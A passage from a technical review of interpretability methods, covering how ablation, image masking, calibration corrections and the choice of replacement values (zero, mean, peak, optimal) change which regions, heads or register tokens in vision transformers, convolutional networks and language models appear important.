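A head can contribute to a model's output even when ablating it has almost no effect. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review that deals mainly with language models, Kadem and Zheng (2026) give two reasons. Two components may duplicate each other, like the beak and the wing in the earlier bird classifier, and later components can compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Much reasoning about ablation assumes that removing component A has the same effect whatever component B is doing, which is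 often false in neural networks.

Dropout, a common training method, encourages networks to duplicate information. It switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues reason that a network could adapt by copying the information in one unit to several others, making just enough copies to withstand the loss of the share of units that dropout removes. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Ablating up to that share of units hardly reduced accuracy on the training images. Past that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the correct ones. These results fit the copying explanation, though the experiment didn't look for the copies.

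Bau and colleagues (2020) found a channel in an image generator that responds to parts of windows, but they also found images with windows in which the channel was inactive. Silencing the channel on such an image would change nothing, so someone might conclude that it has no part in drawing windows.

Compensation is harder to detect than duplication, because the backup component does nothing until the ablation happens. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the bird logit. A later head B adds nothing when A's contribution is present, and 2 points when it is missing:

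| Ablated | Fall in the bird logit |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |

Ablating A makes it look a third as important as it is, and ablating B makes it look useless. An edge ablation of the kind Miller and colleagues describe gives another number for A. If the final step that computes the logit receives the replacement for A's output but B still receives the original, B stays inactive and the logit falls by 3 instead of 1. Both numbers are correct, since 1 is how much the logit would fall if the model lost A, and 3 is how much A contributed on this photograph. A researcher needs the first number to remove a harmful behaviour from the model and the second to explain a prediction.

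Ablating components in groups can expose both problems, but the number of groups grows quickly. ViT-Base has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups may matter too. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which at each step removes the channel whose removal lowers a class's accuracy most. Removing the 5 best channels for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. The search can still miss exact duplicates. If two channels carry identical information and the model needs only one of them, removing the first has no effect on accuracy, so the search may never select it.

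Sufficiency tests do better with duplicates but miss components that are useful only together, as Heimersheim and Nanda's two circuits illustrated. Izadi and colleagues make the same argument about duplicate patches. When several patches show similar evidence, removing any one of them has little effect, but CAAP inserts each one by itself and can score all of them highly.

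## How far masked images mislead a model

Painting over part of a photograph hides evidence from a classifier, but it also adds black squares that the classifier may react to. Jain and colleagues measured this reaction, called missingness bias, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million). They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, painting the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. They report most results as curves, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

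### From flatworm to crossword puzzle

One photograph shows a flatworm, which both models recognize. With patches missing, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were gone. ViT-S either kept the label "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug". ResNet-50 answered "crossword puzzle" when random patches were missing, and the scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword grid.

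Across the dataset, ResNet-50's predictions were also concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when a random half of each image was blacked out. Jain and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the predicted classes, which is higher when predictions are spread more evenly. A classifier that predicts 1,000 classes equally often has an entropy of about 10 bits. If half of its predictions were "crossword puzzle" and the rest were spread evenly, the entropy would be about 6 bits. ResNet-50's entropy fell severely as more patches were blacked out, while ViT-S's predictions stayed roughly evenly spread.

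Jain and colleagues also counted how often removing patches changed a model's prediction. They removed patches at random, most salient first or least salient first, measuring a patch's saliency by its average value in an attribution map of a standard ResNet-50. The least salient patches are usually background, so removing them should do little if predictions change only because evidence is gone. But ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly in all three orders, though at different rates. ViT-S usually kept its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that saliency is only a rough guide to relevance, so some of the patches ranked least salient may have mattered.

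If a prediction changes only because the mask hides evidence, the new label should be similar to the old one. When the mask hides a flatworm's head, a classifier should predict something like a sea slug, not a crossword puzzle. Jain and colleagues tested this on photographs whose prediction had changed. They measured the similarity between the old and new labels by how close they are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of kinds. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones, while ViT-S's remained related. I find this the most convincing of the three measurements because it distinguishes a sensible guess from a reaction to the mask.

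Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found another sign that the pattern of the mask matters. When they blacked out 16 by 16 patches, ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster if the patches were random than if they covered the most salient parts first, even though hiding the object should do more harm. They explain that the most salient patches tend to lie side by side and form one dark area, while random patches form a maze-like grid.

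Jain and colleagues got similar results when they replaced black with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel, and when they replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, VGG-16 or Inception V3. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still contains evidence, and they could roughly tell what was in a photograph even when all of it was blurred. The bias was present at every patch size they tried, from 14 to 56 pixels, but was weaker for very large patches.

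Removing people from photographs is closer to how auditors use masks. Jain and colleagues trained both models to list the objects in everyday scenes from MS-COCO, then removed the people from 21,634 images and compared the lists of other objects before and after. ViT-S's lists changed less than ResNet-50's. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than the crossword puzzles, because a person can be legitimate evidence for a skateboard or a tennis racket. ResNet-50's lists may have changed more partly because it relies more on such context.

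### LIME maps that change with the paint

The bias matters most for methods that query a model on many masked images, such as LIME. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k highest-scoring patches in each map and divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two patches, for a score of about 0.05. ResNet-50's maps agreed across colours only slightly better than random maps did.

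These eight colours are extreme. They include black, white, pure magenta and pure green, but not grey, which is one of the most common fills. Maps made with black and grey might agree better than maps made with black and magenta. Even so, a researcher who used only one colour could not tell how much of the map came from that choice.

Jain and colleagues then checked whether the maps identified patches that matter. They removed the k highest-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction changed, which should happen sooner with a better map. They tested four rankings on each model:

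- the model's own LIME map
- the LIME map of a model with the same architecture, trained from a different random start
- the LIME map of the other architecture
- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the random ranking did as well as the model's own explanation. On ViT-S, the model's own map worked best, followed by the map from the other ViT-S, while the ResNet-50 map and the random ranking had little effect. A different explanation method, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, also did no better than random on ResNet-50.

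The failure on ResNet-50 has two possible causes. LIME may have produced bad maps, because it computed them from biased predictions, or the test may fail to identify good maps, because black patches change the prediction wherever they are. Jain and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the test. When they retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its own map did better than the other three rankings. But retraining changed both the model that LIME explained and the model used in the test, so the result can't show whether the maps or the test caused the original failure.

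Jain and colleagues trained a second ViT-S with half of its tokens dropped, and it kept its predictions on incomplete images about as often as the original. If shortened sequences disrupted the original model, training on them should have helped, as the equivalent training helped ResNet-50 a great deal. This is the best evidence that dropping tokens does little damage of its own, although the two ViT-S models may have kept their predictions on different photographs.

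### How much of the benefit comes from dropping tokens

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so we can't credit the whole difference to token dropping. A transformer may also cope better with black squares.

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues tested ViT-S with the patches painted black as well as with their tokens dropped. Both versions showed much less bias than ResNet-50 in the entropy of the predicted classes, the share of changed predictions and the WordNet similarity. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias more than painting the patches black, so the transformer accounts for a substantial part of the benefit and token dropping adds to it. Jain and colleagues don't quantify either part.

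Training may account for some of the difference that remains between the architectures. Jain and colleagues trained both models with only random crops and horizontal flips. Modern recipes often add stronger distortions, some of which put grey patches into the training images. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when they masked images. A ResNet-50 with a modern recipe may therefore be much less biased than the one Jain and colleagues tested. However, Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that such training isn't enough to stop a network from relying on the shape of the mask.

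### A mask at every layer

Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to get a similar effect, which they call layer masking. Ordinary masking changes the image once and lets the network process the black or grey area as if it were part of the scene. Layer masking keeps track of the hole as the image passes through the network:

1. Before each convolution, set the cells inside the hole to zero. Then fill the cells along its edge with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat this inwards until the filled border is as wide as the filter.
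2. Apply the convolution.
3. Update the mask. A cell of the output counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell.
4. At the end of the network, average each feature map over the visible cells only.

The filled border is meant to prevent false edges. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used zeros alone on a photograph of a dog, the filters responded strongly along the top of the hole, where the picture stopped. With the border, this response disappeared.

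ResNet-50 stayed over 70% accurate on ImageNet when layer masking removed up to half of the 16 by 16 patches, compared with about 76% on complete photographs. It did much worse when the patches were painted black or grey. This comparison is cleaner than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-S because the trained weights and visible pixels are the same and only the method of removal differs. The network could still identify the object from the remaining pixels, so most of the additional loss with black patches came from the black patches themselves rather than from the missing pixels.

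LIME maps made with layer masking also matched the salient parts of the photographs better than maps made with black or grey masking. This suggests that both the LIME maps of ResNet-50 and the test itself were flawed in Jain and colleagues' work. But salience here depends on which parts are supposed to matter for the class, and a classifier may use other parts.

Layer masking has drawbacks. It needs access to every layer, so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's server. The network also never trained on activations with a filled border, so they may still be out of distribution, though the accuracy figures suggest this does little harm. Since the border copies the surroundings, a small hole in a uniform area such as fur may receive values close to the ones removed.

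### Occlusion tolerance and masked pretraining

Many image models no longer resemble Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50, which is the strongest reason to think the problem is shrinking. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the input randomly blacked out. In their own tests, DeiT, a vision transformer trained to need less data, withstood masking better than ResNet-50 did, even when ResNet-50 used layer masking.

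Some encoders go further and learn from masked images. A masked autoencoder, or MAE, hides part of each image during its first stage of training and learns to reconstruct what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared an MAE with two other models of the same ViT-B/16 architecture. One had trained on labels, and the other, DINO, had learned without labels by matching the outputs of two copies of the network. For each photograph, they removed the tokens whose individual removal had lowered the confidence in the correct class most. The average falls in confidence were:

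| Tokens removed, out of 196 | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The MAE lost less than half as much confidence as the other two models when 20 tokens were missing. This may be because masked pretraining makes missing patches ordinary input for the model. It may also be because the MAE spreads its reliance over more of the image, since Kang and colleagues found that it depended more, per patch, on the object's surroundings than the other two did. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare removing tokens with any other fill.

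Tolerance to masking reduces the mask's side effects, but it also makes a region's importance harder to measure. If a model can recognize a bird from a fifth of the picture, its score will barely change when one region is masked, because the rest of the picture is enough. Region maps depend on these changes, and a small drop may mean either that the region is unimportant or that the model has plenty of other evidence.

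A model's tolerance of black patches on ImageNet doesn't guarantee that it will tolerate them on other images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. In one example, it correctly classified the complete scan as "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, predictions shifted towards "healthy" as more patches were blacked out, even when the researchers avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. An auditor who masked the background of these scans could conclude that the classifier relied on it, when the black patches themselves had shifted the prediction towards "healthy".

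Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias as the divergence between two sets of class frequencies:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies on masked images ‖ class frequencies on complete images)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and grows as they move apart. If a classifier answers "tumour" for half of the complete scans and "healthy" for 60% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.02. If it answers "healthy" for 80% of the masked scans, the bias is 0.19. Retraining on masked images reduced the bias to 0.0007 for brain scans, but left a bias of 0.027 for chest X-rays and 0.022 for slides of breast tissue. A simple correction of the logits often did better than attention masking, which should have the same effect as dropping tokens.

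### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining replaces the model and layer masking changes how it computes, so some researchers instead leave the network unchanged and correct its output. They start from calibration, meaning that a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier labels many photographs "bee" with 99% confidence, 99% of them show bees.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that a classifier's confidence stops matching its accuracy when images are masked. This affects most region maps, because they are built from changes in probability. Suppose that a classifier with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time on complete photographs, but only 60% of the time on masked ones. If its confidence falls from 95% to 90% when a region is masked,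 that drop understates how much accuracy it has lost.

They measure the mismatch with a calibration error:

CE = E[D_KL(P(Y | f(X)) ‖ f(X))]

Here f(X) gives the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes, and P(Y | f(X)) is how often each class is correct when the classifier gives those probabilities. With two classes, a classifier that assigns 90% to its predicted class but is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.31.

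Decker and colleagues also prove how the error enters a measure of importance. Let v(S) be how much a classifier's loss falls when the regions in S are visible, compared with an image where everything is masked. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, it splits into three parts:

v(S) = D_KL(P(Y) ‖ f(everything masked)) + I(f(only S visible); Y) − CE(only S visible)

The middle term is what a researcher wants to know: how much information the classifier's output carries about the class when the classifier sees only S. The first term is nonzero if the classifier's output on a fully masked image differs from the actual class frequencies, for example because it predicts "maze". The last term is the calibration error. If the classifier is calibrated under every mask, the first and last terms are zero and v(S) equals the middle term.

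Their correction, ReCalX, works as follows:

1. Divide the possible shares of masked pixels into ten equal ranges.
2. For each range, take 200 labelled images and mask each of them in 10 random ways, which gives 2,000 masked images.
3. Find the number T, called a temperature, that gives the lowest loss on these images when it divides all of the logits.
4. When an explanation method queries the classifier on a masked image, divide the logits by the T for that share of masked pixels.

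Ordinary temperature scaling fits a single temperature, T, on unmasked images. The table shows the highest calibration error across all masking levels on ImageNet, with masked pixels set to zero. SigLIP, which Decker and colleagues used as a classifier, was trained to match images with text.

| Model | No correction | One temperature from complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
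| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Before correction, the vision transformer and SigLIP had lower errors than the two convolutional networks, but their errors were still substantial. Fitting a temperature on complete images increased the vision transformer's error. When the masked region was filled with blur instead of zeros, the uncorrected error fell to 0.037 for the vision transformer and 0.055 for SigLIP, but ResNet-50's hardly changed, at 0.416. Larger masks did not always produce larger errors, since ResNet-50's error was highest when only a little of the image was missing.

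The explanations improved less than the calibration did. LIME maps became more stable under tiny changes to the image. On a measure where lower is better, the average fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for the vision transformer and from 1.35 to 1.19 for ResNet-50. An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared maps of Shapley values with the regions that people consider important. Shapley values average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions. After ReCalX, the rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for the vision transformer and from 0.16 to 0.24 for DenseNet. These correlations are still low, and a map can agree with people without accurately describing the classifier. In the later paper, Decker and colleagues also ran remove-and-retrain tests, which check the maps more directly, but only on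 tabular data.

Decker and colleagues also bound how far miscalibration can distort the map of a single image, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With probability 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the actual map and the calibrated one is at most twice the worst calibration error plus √(8 log(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, the square root alone is about 4.9, but the squared difference can never exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

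ReCalX can't repair the errors that Jain and colleagues found, because dividing the logits by a temperature preserves the order of the classes. Suppose that a masked photograph of a bird gets logits of 6 for "crossword puzzle", 4 for "bird" and 0 for a third class. The probabilities are 88%, 12% and almost 0%. Dividing the logits by 2 changes them to 71%, 26% and 4%, but the model still predicts "crossword puzzle". Decker and colleagues count the preserved order as an advantage, because the corrected classifier makes the same predictions as the one they want to explain.

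Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, does change predictions. It replaces the logits z of a masked image with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector, so it can lower the logit for "healthy" and raise the one for "tumour". They fit W and b so that the corrected logits for a masked image predict the class the classifier chose for the complete image. W and b contain 6 numbers for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where overfitting becomes a risk. In their tests on medical data, MCal greatly reduced the bias and also improved accuracy at every level of masking.

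They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the output, not a deep flaw in what the network has learned. Their evidence supports this for a few medical tasks with few classes. But their measure compares only the totals for each class, so a classifier that labeled masked images at random, in the right proportions, would have zero bias. The gain in accuracy rules out labeling that crude. It doesn't show that the corrected score for a particular image reflects the regions still visible, because a correction that sees only the logits can't recover evidence the network lost in an earlier layer.

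### Which claims about regions hold up

Claims are most at risk when they rest on many small, scattered masks applied to a convolutional network that has never trained with them. A LIME map of such a network may depend more on the fill colour than on the photograph. Rankings of attribution methods by how fast masking changes the predictions are also doubtful unless the researchers showed that a random ranking does worse. But when Hesse and colleagues blanked out one large patch at a time, their ranking of methods changed only moderately after they fine-tuned the classifier on such images.

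Claims based on a single large mask are safer, though the size of the effect may be wrong. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning removed only about a third of the accuracy loss from the patch that did the most harm when masked, so that patch still mattered even if the blank itself caused that whole third.

The new prediction often shows whether the mask itself caused the change. When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face, the label changed to "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. Missingness bias would more likely have produced a maze or a carton. So their conclusion that the classifier used the dog's face still holds. Readers can't make this check when a paper reports only a fall in confidence.

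A finding that masking a region changes nothing is also fairly reliable, because the bias usually makes regions look more important than they are. It can be wrong when the mask pushes the output in the same direction as the evidence it hides. In the brain scans, black patches favoured "healthy", so masking the healthy tissue in a healthy patient's scan could leave the prediction unchanged even if the classifier had relied on that tissue.

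A claim about an exact amount, such as "the face accounts for 0.3 of the probability", requires a model that is calibrated on masked images. Otherwise, the change in probability combines the effect of losing evidence with the effect of miscalibration. Comparisons between architectures are even less reliable. If black patches change a ResNet's predictions more often than a transformer's, the ResNet may rely on more of the image, or it may only be worse at ignoring black patches.

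Dropping tokens removes most of the known bias in vision transformers, but the answer still depends on the removal method. Kang and colleagues tested whether each of three models relied more on an object's surroundings than on the object in 4,375 images, once by dropping tokens and once by adding noise to the pixels. The two methods gave the same answer for 59.5% of the images with the model trained on labels, 65.8% with the MAE and 79.5% with DINO. Some disagreement is expected, because the token measure averages over patches while the noise measure compares whole areas, and the noise left part of the evidence visible. Still, the methods disagreed on about two in five images for the model trained on labels, so a claim that a classifier relies on the background of a particular photograph needs support from more than one removal method.

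## How the replacement value changes which components look important

Ablation leaves the image unchanged, but the replacement activation can be out of distribution, just as a masked image can. How far out of distribution it is depends on the replacement value. The same component can look indispensable with one value and irrelevant with another.

### Overwriting the registers of DINOv3

Register tokens, which have no place in the image, give the clearest example. Parodi and colleagues tested them in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They used DINOv2 both without registers and with four, and DINOv3, which has four. Each model came in a small version with 21 million parameters (ViT-S) and a base version with 86 million (ViT-B). The weights stayed fixed, and four tasks measured the quality of the features:

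- Classification: a single linear layer predicts one of 1,000 ImageNet classes from the class token.
- Retrieval: given one altered copy of a photograph, find the other altered copy among those of 2,000 photographs.
- Correspondence: match each patch of one image to the patch that shows the same thing in another.
- Segmentation: a linear layer assigns each patch to an object category, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and the true areas.

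Parodi and colleagues overwrote the registers after every layer, not just once. A register normally gathers information about the image in one layer and passes it on in the next, and overwriting it each time closes that route. They tried four replacements: zeros, the register's average at that layer over 5,000 photographs, random noise with the same average and variance, and the register's value on another photograph, shuffled afresh at every layer. These are the results for the small DINOv3, with a column for how similar the patch features stayed to the originals (1 means that they point in the same direction):

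| Registers replaced with | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation | Similarity of patch features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
| Average | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| Another photograph's registers | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

A researcher who had only zeroed the registers would have ranked them among the most important parts of the model, while one who had only replaced them with their average would have concluded that they matter less than four random patch tokens. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered classification accuracy only from 62.0% to 61.5%.

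The same thing happened in the other models. Zeroing lowered the base DINOv3's accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8%, while each of the other replacements gave 73.4%. In the small DINOv2 with registers, zeroing lowered accuracy less, from 67.3% to 48.4%, and the other replacements kept it within about a point of the intact model's. Computing the average from 100 photographs instead of 5,000 changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

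The comparison covers only three of the four tasks, because Parodi and colleagues report retrieval results only for zeroing. Zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowered the retrieval score by just 0.6 points, possibly because retrieval compares two copies that both went through the same damaged network. If zeroing shifts both sets of features in the same way, the copies still match each other, even though a classifier would no longer classify them correctly.

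### How far zeroing moves the network

Parodi and colleagues also measured how much each replacement disturbed the network's attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of attention weights are identical and grows as they move apart. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, zeroing the registers gave a divergence of 0.177, while replacing them with the average gave 0.001. For the small DINOv2 with registers, the divergences were 0.144 and 0.005. Because 0.001 is rounded, the exact ratio for DINOv3 is uncertain, but the gap is very large.

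The network's heavy attention to registers probably explains why zeroing them does so much more harm than zeroing patches. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the class token gives 29.1% of its attention to the four registers. If zeroed registers attracted no attention, each of the class token's other attention weights would have to grow by about 41% (1/0.709 ≈ 1.41) to keep the total at 1. The actual change is more complicated, because the patch tokens have also changed by then.

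The divergence grows from layer to layer, which Parodi and colleagues interpret as damage cascading through the network. They may well be right, but their experiment zeros the registers again after every layer, so we would expect the divergence to grow even if each zeroing did only local harm. Zeroing the registers only once, at an early layer, would show how far a single change spreads.

Parodi and colleagues argue that the replacements that did no harm still alter the model's internal state, so the stable scores can't be dismissed as the result of doing nothing. For DINOv2, the similarities of 0.95 to 0.96 support this. For DINOv3 they are 0.998 or higher, so the replacements changed very little. Perhaps the later layers don't use whatever distinguishes one photograph's registers from another's, or perhaps the registers hardly differ between photographs. They do differ in some way, since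 Parodi and colleagues could decode an image's class from individual registers, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information.

### The class token as a control

To check that replacing a token with its average can do harm, Parodi and colleagues also tried it on the class token. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes and the same as with zeroing. They conclude that the class token holds content specific to each image and that the insensitivity to replacement is particular to registers.

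This is surely correct, but the experiment could hardly have come out any other way. The linear classifier uses only the class token, and the researchers overwrote that token after every layer, including the last. The classifier therefore received the same vector for every photograph and gave each the same label, which is right once in a thousand times. The control shows that average replacement can detect a loss, but not how sensitive it is in less extreme cases, such as when a component carries a little image-specific content that the model could partly do without.

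The control was also not run on the result where it would have been most useful. In the small DINOv2 without registers, zeroing the class token lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7%, although segmentation uses only the patch tokens. With registers, the loss was under a point. Parodi and colleagues infer that registers protect the patches from depending on the class token. But the 37-point drop comes from zeroing, which overstated the importance of the registers' content by about as much. If replacing the class token with its average had restored most of the segmentation score, the patches in the model without registers would have depended only on having some plausible class token to attend to. Registers may still protect the patches, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone repeats the test with another replacement.

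### Must something be there, or something specific?

Zeroing a component also removes its average activation, which the other replacements preserve, so the loss from zeroing has two parts:

loss from zeroing = loss from using the average + extra loss from removing the average too

Zeroing DINOv3's registers causes a drop of 36.6 points, of which −0.1 comes from losing information specific to the image and 36.7 from the additional effect of using zeros. For the class token, the entire 61.9-point drop comes from losing image-specific information. Zeroing tests whether the model needs any value in that position, while substituting the average or another photograph's value tests whether it needs information about this image. The zeroing result is the relevant one for deciding whether registers can be removed to save computation. The substitution result is the relevant one for finding out whether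 the registers carried information that the image showed a bird, and the 36.6 figure would badly mislead someone asking that question.

Even the 36.7 points have two possible explanations. The later layers may rely on the registers' average as a kind of constant, or the zeros may cause the harm. A zeroed register stays in the sequence, where other tokens can still attend to it. The grey square over the bird has the same ambiguity. Deleting the register tokens from the sequence, as researchers do with patches, would remove the average without putting a foreign vector in its place. If deletion did much less harm than zeroing, the zeros would be the main cause.

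Zeroing one register at a time doesn't settle the matter either. In the base DINOv3, zeroing each of the four registers alone lowered the score by 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.7 points, 5.2 in total, while zeroing all four together lowered it by 36.5. Perhaps any register can stand in for the others, or perhaps the network tolerates one strange vector but not four.

#### A defence of zeroing

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) defend zero ablation in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of language models. They looked for attention heads that become active when a model is trained further to reason through mathematics problems, then zeroed groups of 5 to 10 such heads and measured the model's scores. They agree that other replacements are often preferable for describing a mechanism precisely, but they wanted to know what happens to performance when a group of heads is turned off completely. Zeroing does this because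 it removes the heads' entire output, including its average.

They also had a practical reason for using zeros instead of averages. An average is a good replacement only if the inputs behind it resemble the input under study, and mathematics prompts vary too much in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they compared five reasoning heads with five heads from the original model's circuit, using averages for each position in the text. Replacing either group lowered the score on competition problems from about 60 to about 50, so the averages did not distinguish the groups.

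The distinction between the two questions is sound, and Park and colleagues present a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. I find the argument from the pilot weaker. If two groups of heads cause the same loss, they may matter equally, and separating them doesn't make a method more accurate. Zeroing separated the groups on the same kind of problem, but in the unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads.

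Zeroing heads associated with trivia questions reduced the same model's score to 0 on all four tests of mathematics and science. Those heads may be essential to everything the model does, but we would also expect these scores if the zeros had broken the model, as they nearly did with the registers. In the larger version of the model, with about 7 billion parameters, zeroing the corresponding heads caused no collapse and raised some scores.

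The practical objection mostly doesn't apply to images, because a vision transformer normally receives the same number of patches in the same positions. A researcher can therefore average the activations at each position separately, and 100 photographs were enough to do this for the registers. Photographs vary in what they show at each position, but a typical value is still much easier to define for them than for a prompt in the middle of a proof.

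### When zero and the average do the same damage

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, give a reason to keep some findings based on zeroing despite the register results. They ablated the individual numbers, which they call neurons, that attention heads produce before the network combines the heads. In a ViT-B/16 classifier, one of the models they tested, they ablated randomly chosen neurons, 10% at a time, until none were left, and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They did this for three random selections and with four replacements.

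One new replacement, "peak ablation", sets a neuron to its most common value, found by sorting its activations over a dataset into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that moving it away from the default adds noise. The channel from the earlier example outputs 12 on photographs with a bird and 8 on the rest. If one photograph in ten has a bird, the channel's average is 8.4, a value it never produces, while its peak is 8. Setting it to 8 removes the information that a bird is present and leaves its output on the other photographs unchanged.

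With half of the neurons ablated, the vision transformer's accuracy was:

| Replacement for half of the neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 80.3% |
| Zero | 48.7% (± 2.5) |
| Average | 48.7% (± 5.4) |
| Peak | 47.7% (± 3.6) |
| Value on an image of random pixels | 39.3% (± 1.8) |

The differences between zero, average and peak replacement are well within the uncertainty. Pochinkov and colleagues report that almost all the variation came from which neurons they happened to select. The replacement value mattered a little more in their language models. With half of the neurons in Mistral 7B ablated, accuracy at predicting the next word fragment was 51.3% with peak, 49.7% with average and 48.0% with zero, compared with 60.1% before ablation.

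These results don't contradict the register study. Pochinkov and colleagues plotted activations in a language model and found that most neurons had a symmetric distribution around zero. For such a neuron, the average, the most common value and zero are nearly the same, so the three replacements are nearly the same intervention. A whole register token is different because it is the running sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added, so its average can be far from zero. If a neuron averages 0.1 and typically varies by 1 in either direction, zero is an ordinary value for it. If a number in a register averages 10 and varies by 1, zero is ten times its usual variation from its average.

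This also helps explain why Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks, replacing activations with their average did more damage than zeroing them. Many channels in these networks output exactly zero when their pattern is absent, so zero is a common value and the average may be rare. Before choosing a replacement, a researcher can check the distribution of the component's activations by running the network once over a few hundred photographs. If values at or near zero are common, zero ablation is probably about as good as the alternatives.

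Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment measures the total damage from ablating large random groups of neurons, so it can't show whether different replacement methods would rank individual neurons the same way. Two methods could both reduce performance by 32 points when half of the neurons are ablated, yet give different rankings of which neurons matter most.

### What a better constant changes

Li and Janson compared the replacements one component at a time, but only in language models. They tested optimal ablation and the older kinds of ablation on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John".

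For this task there is a replacement tailored to each sentence. It takes the activation from the same sentence with other names in it, so that the grammar stays and only the names change. Li and Janson regard this "counterfactual" ablation as the best of the older methods where it is available. They ranked all the attention heads and MLP blocks by the loss that each kind of ablation caused, then compared each ranking with the counterfactual one:

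| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value on another random sentence | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the typical component, about nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing disappeared when a better constant replaced zero. Neither constant contains any information about the sentence, so the difference can't be due to lost information. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. Optimal ablation always causes the smallest loss, so only the size of the difference was uncertain in advance.

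The correlation between zero ablation and counterfactual ablation across GPT-2's heads and MLP blocks is 0.590, so the two methods rank these components considerably differently. A researcher who studied the top few components under zero ablation would often have picked different ones under counterfactual ablation. However, a high correlation with counterfactual ablation is evidence that a method is good only if counterfactual ablation is itself accurate.

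Replacement values also affect claims about circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between components that reproduces some behaviour when every other connection carries replacement activations. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small handle the sentences about Mary and John. This handmade circuit looked poor when Li and Janson filled the unused connections with averages, values from random sentences or counterfactual values, because a computer search then found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

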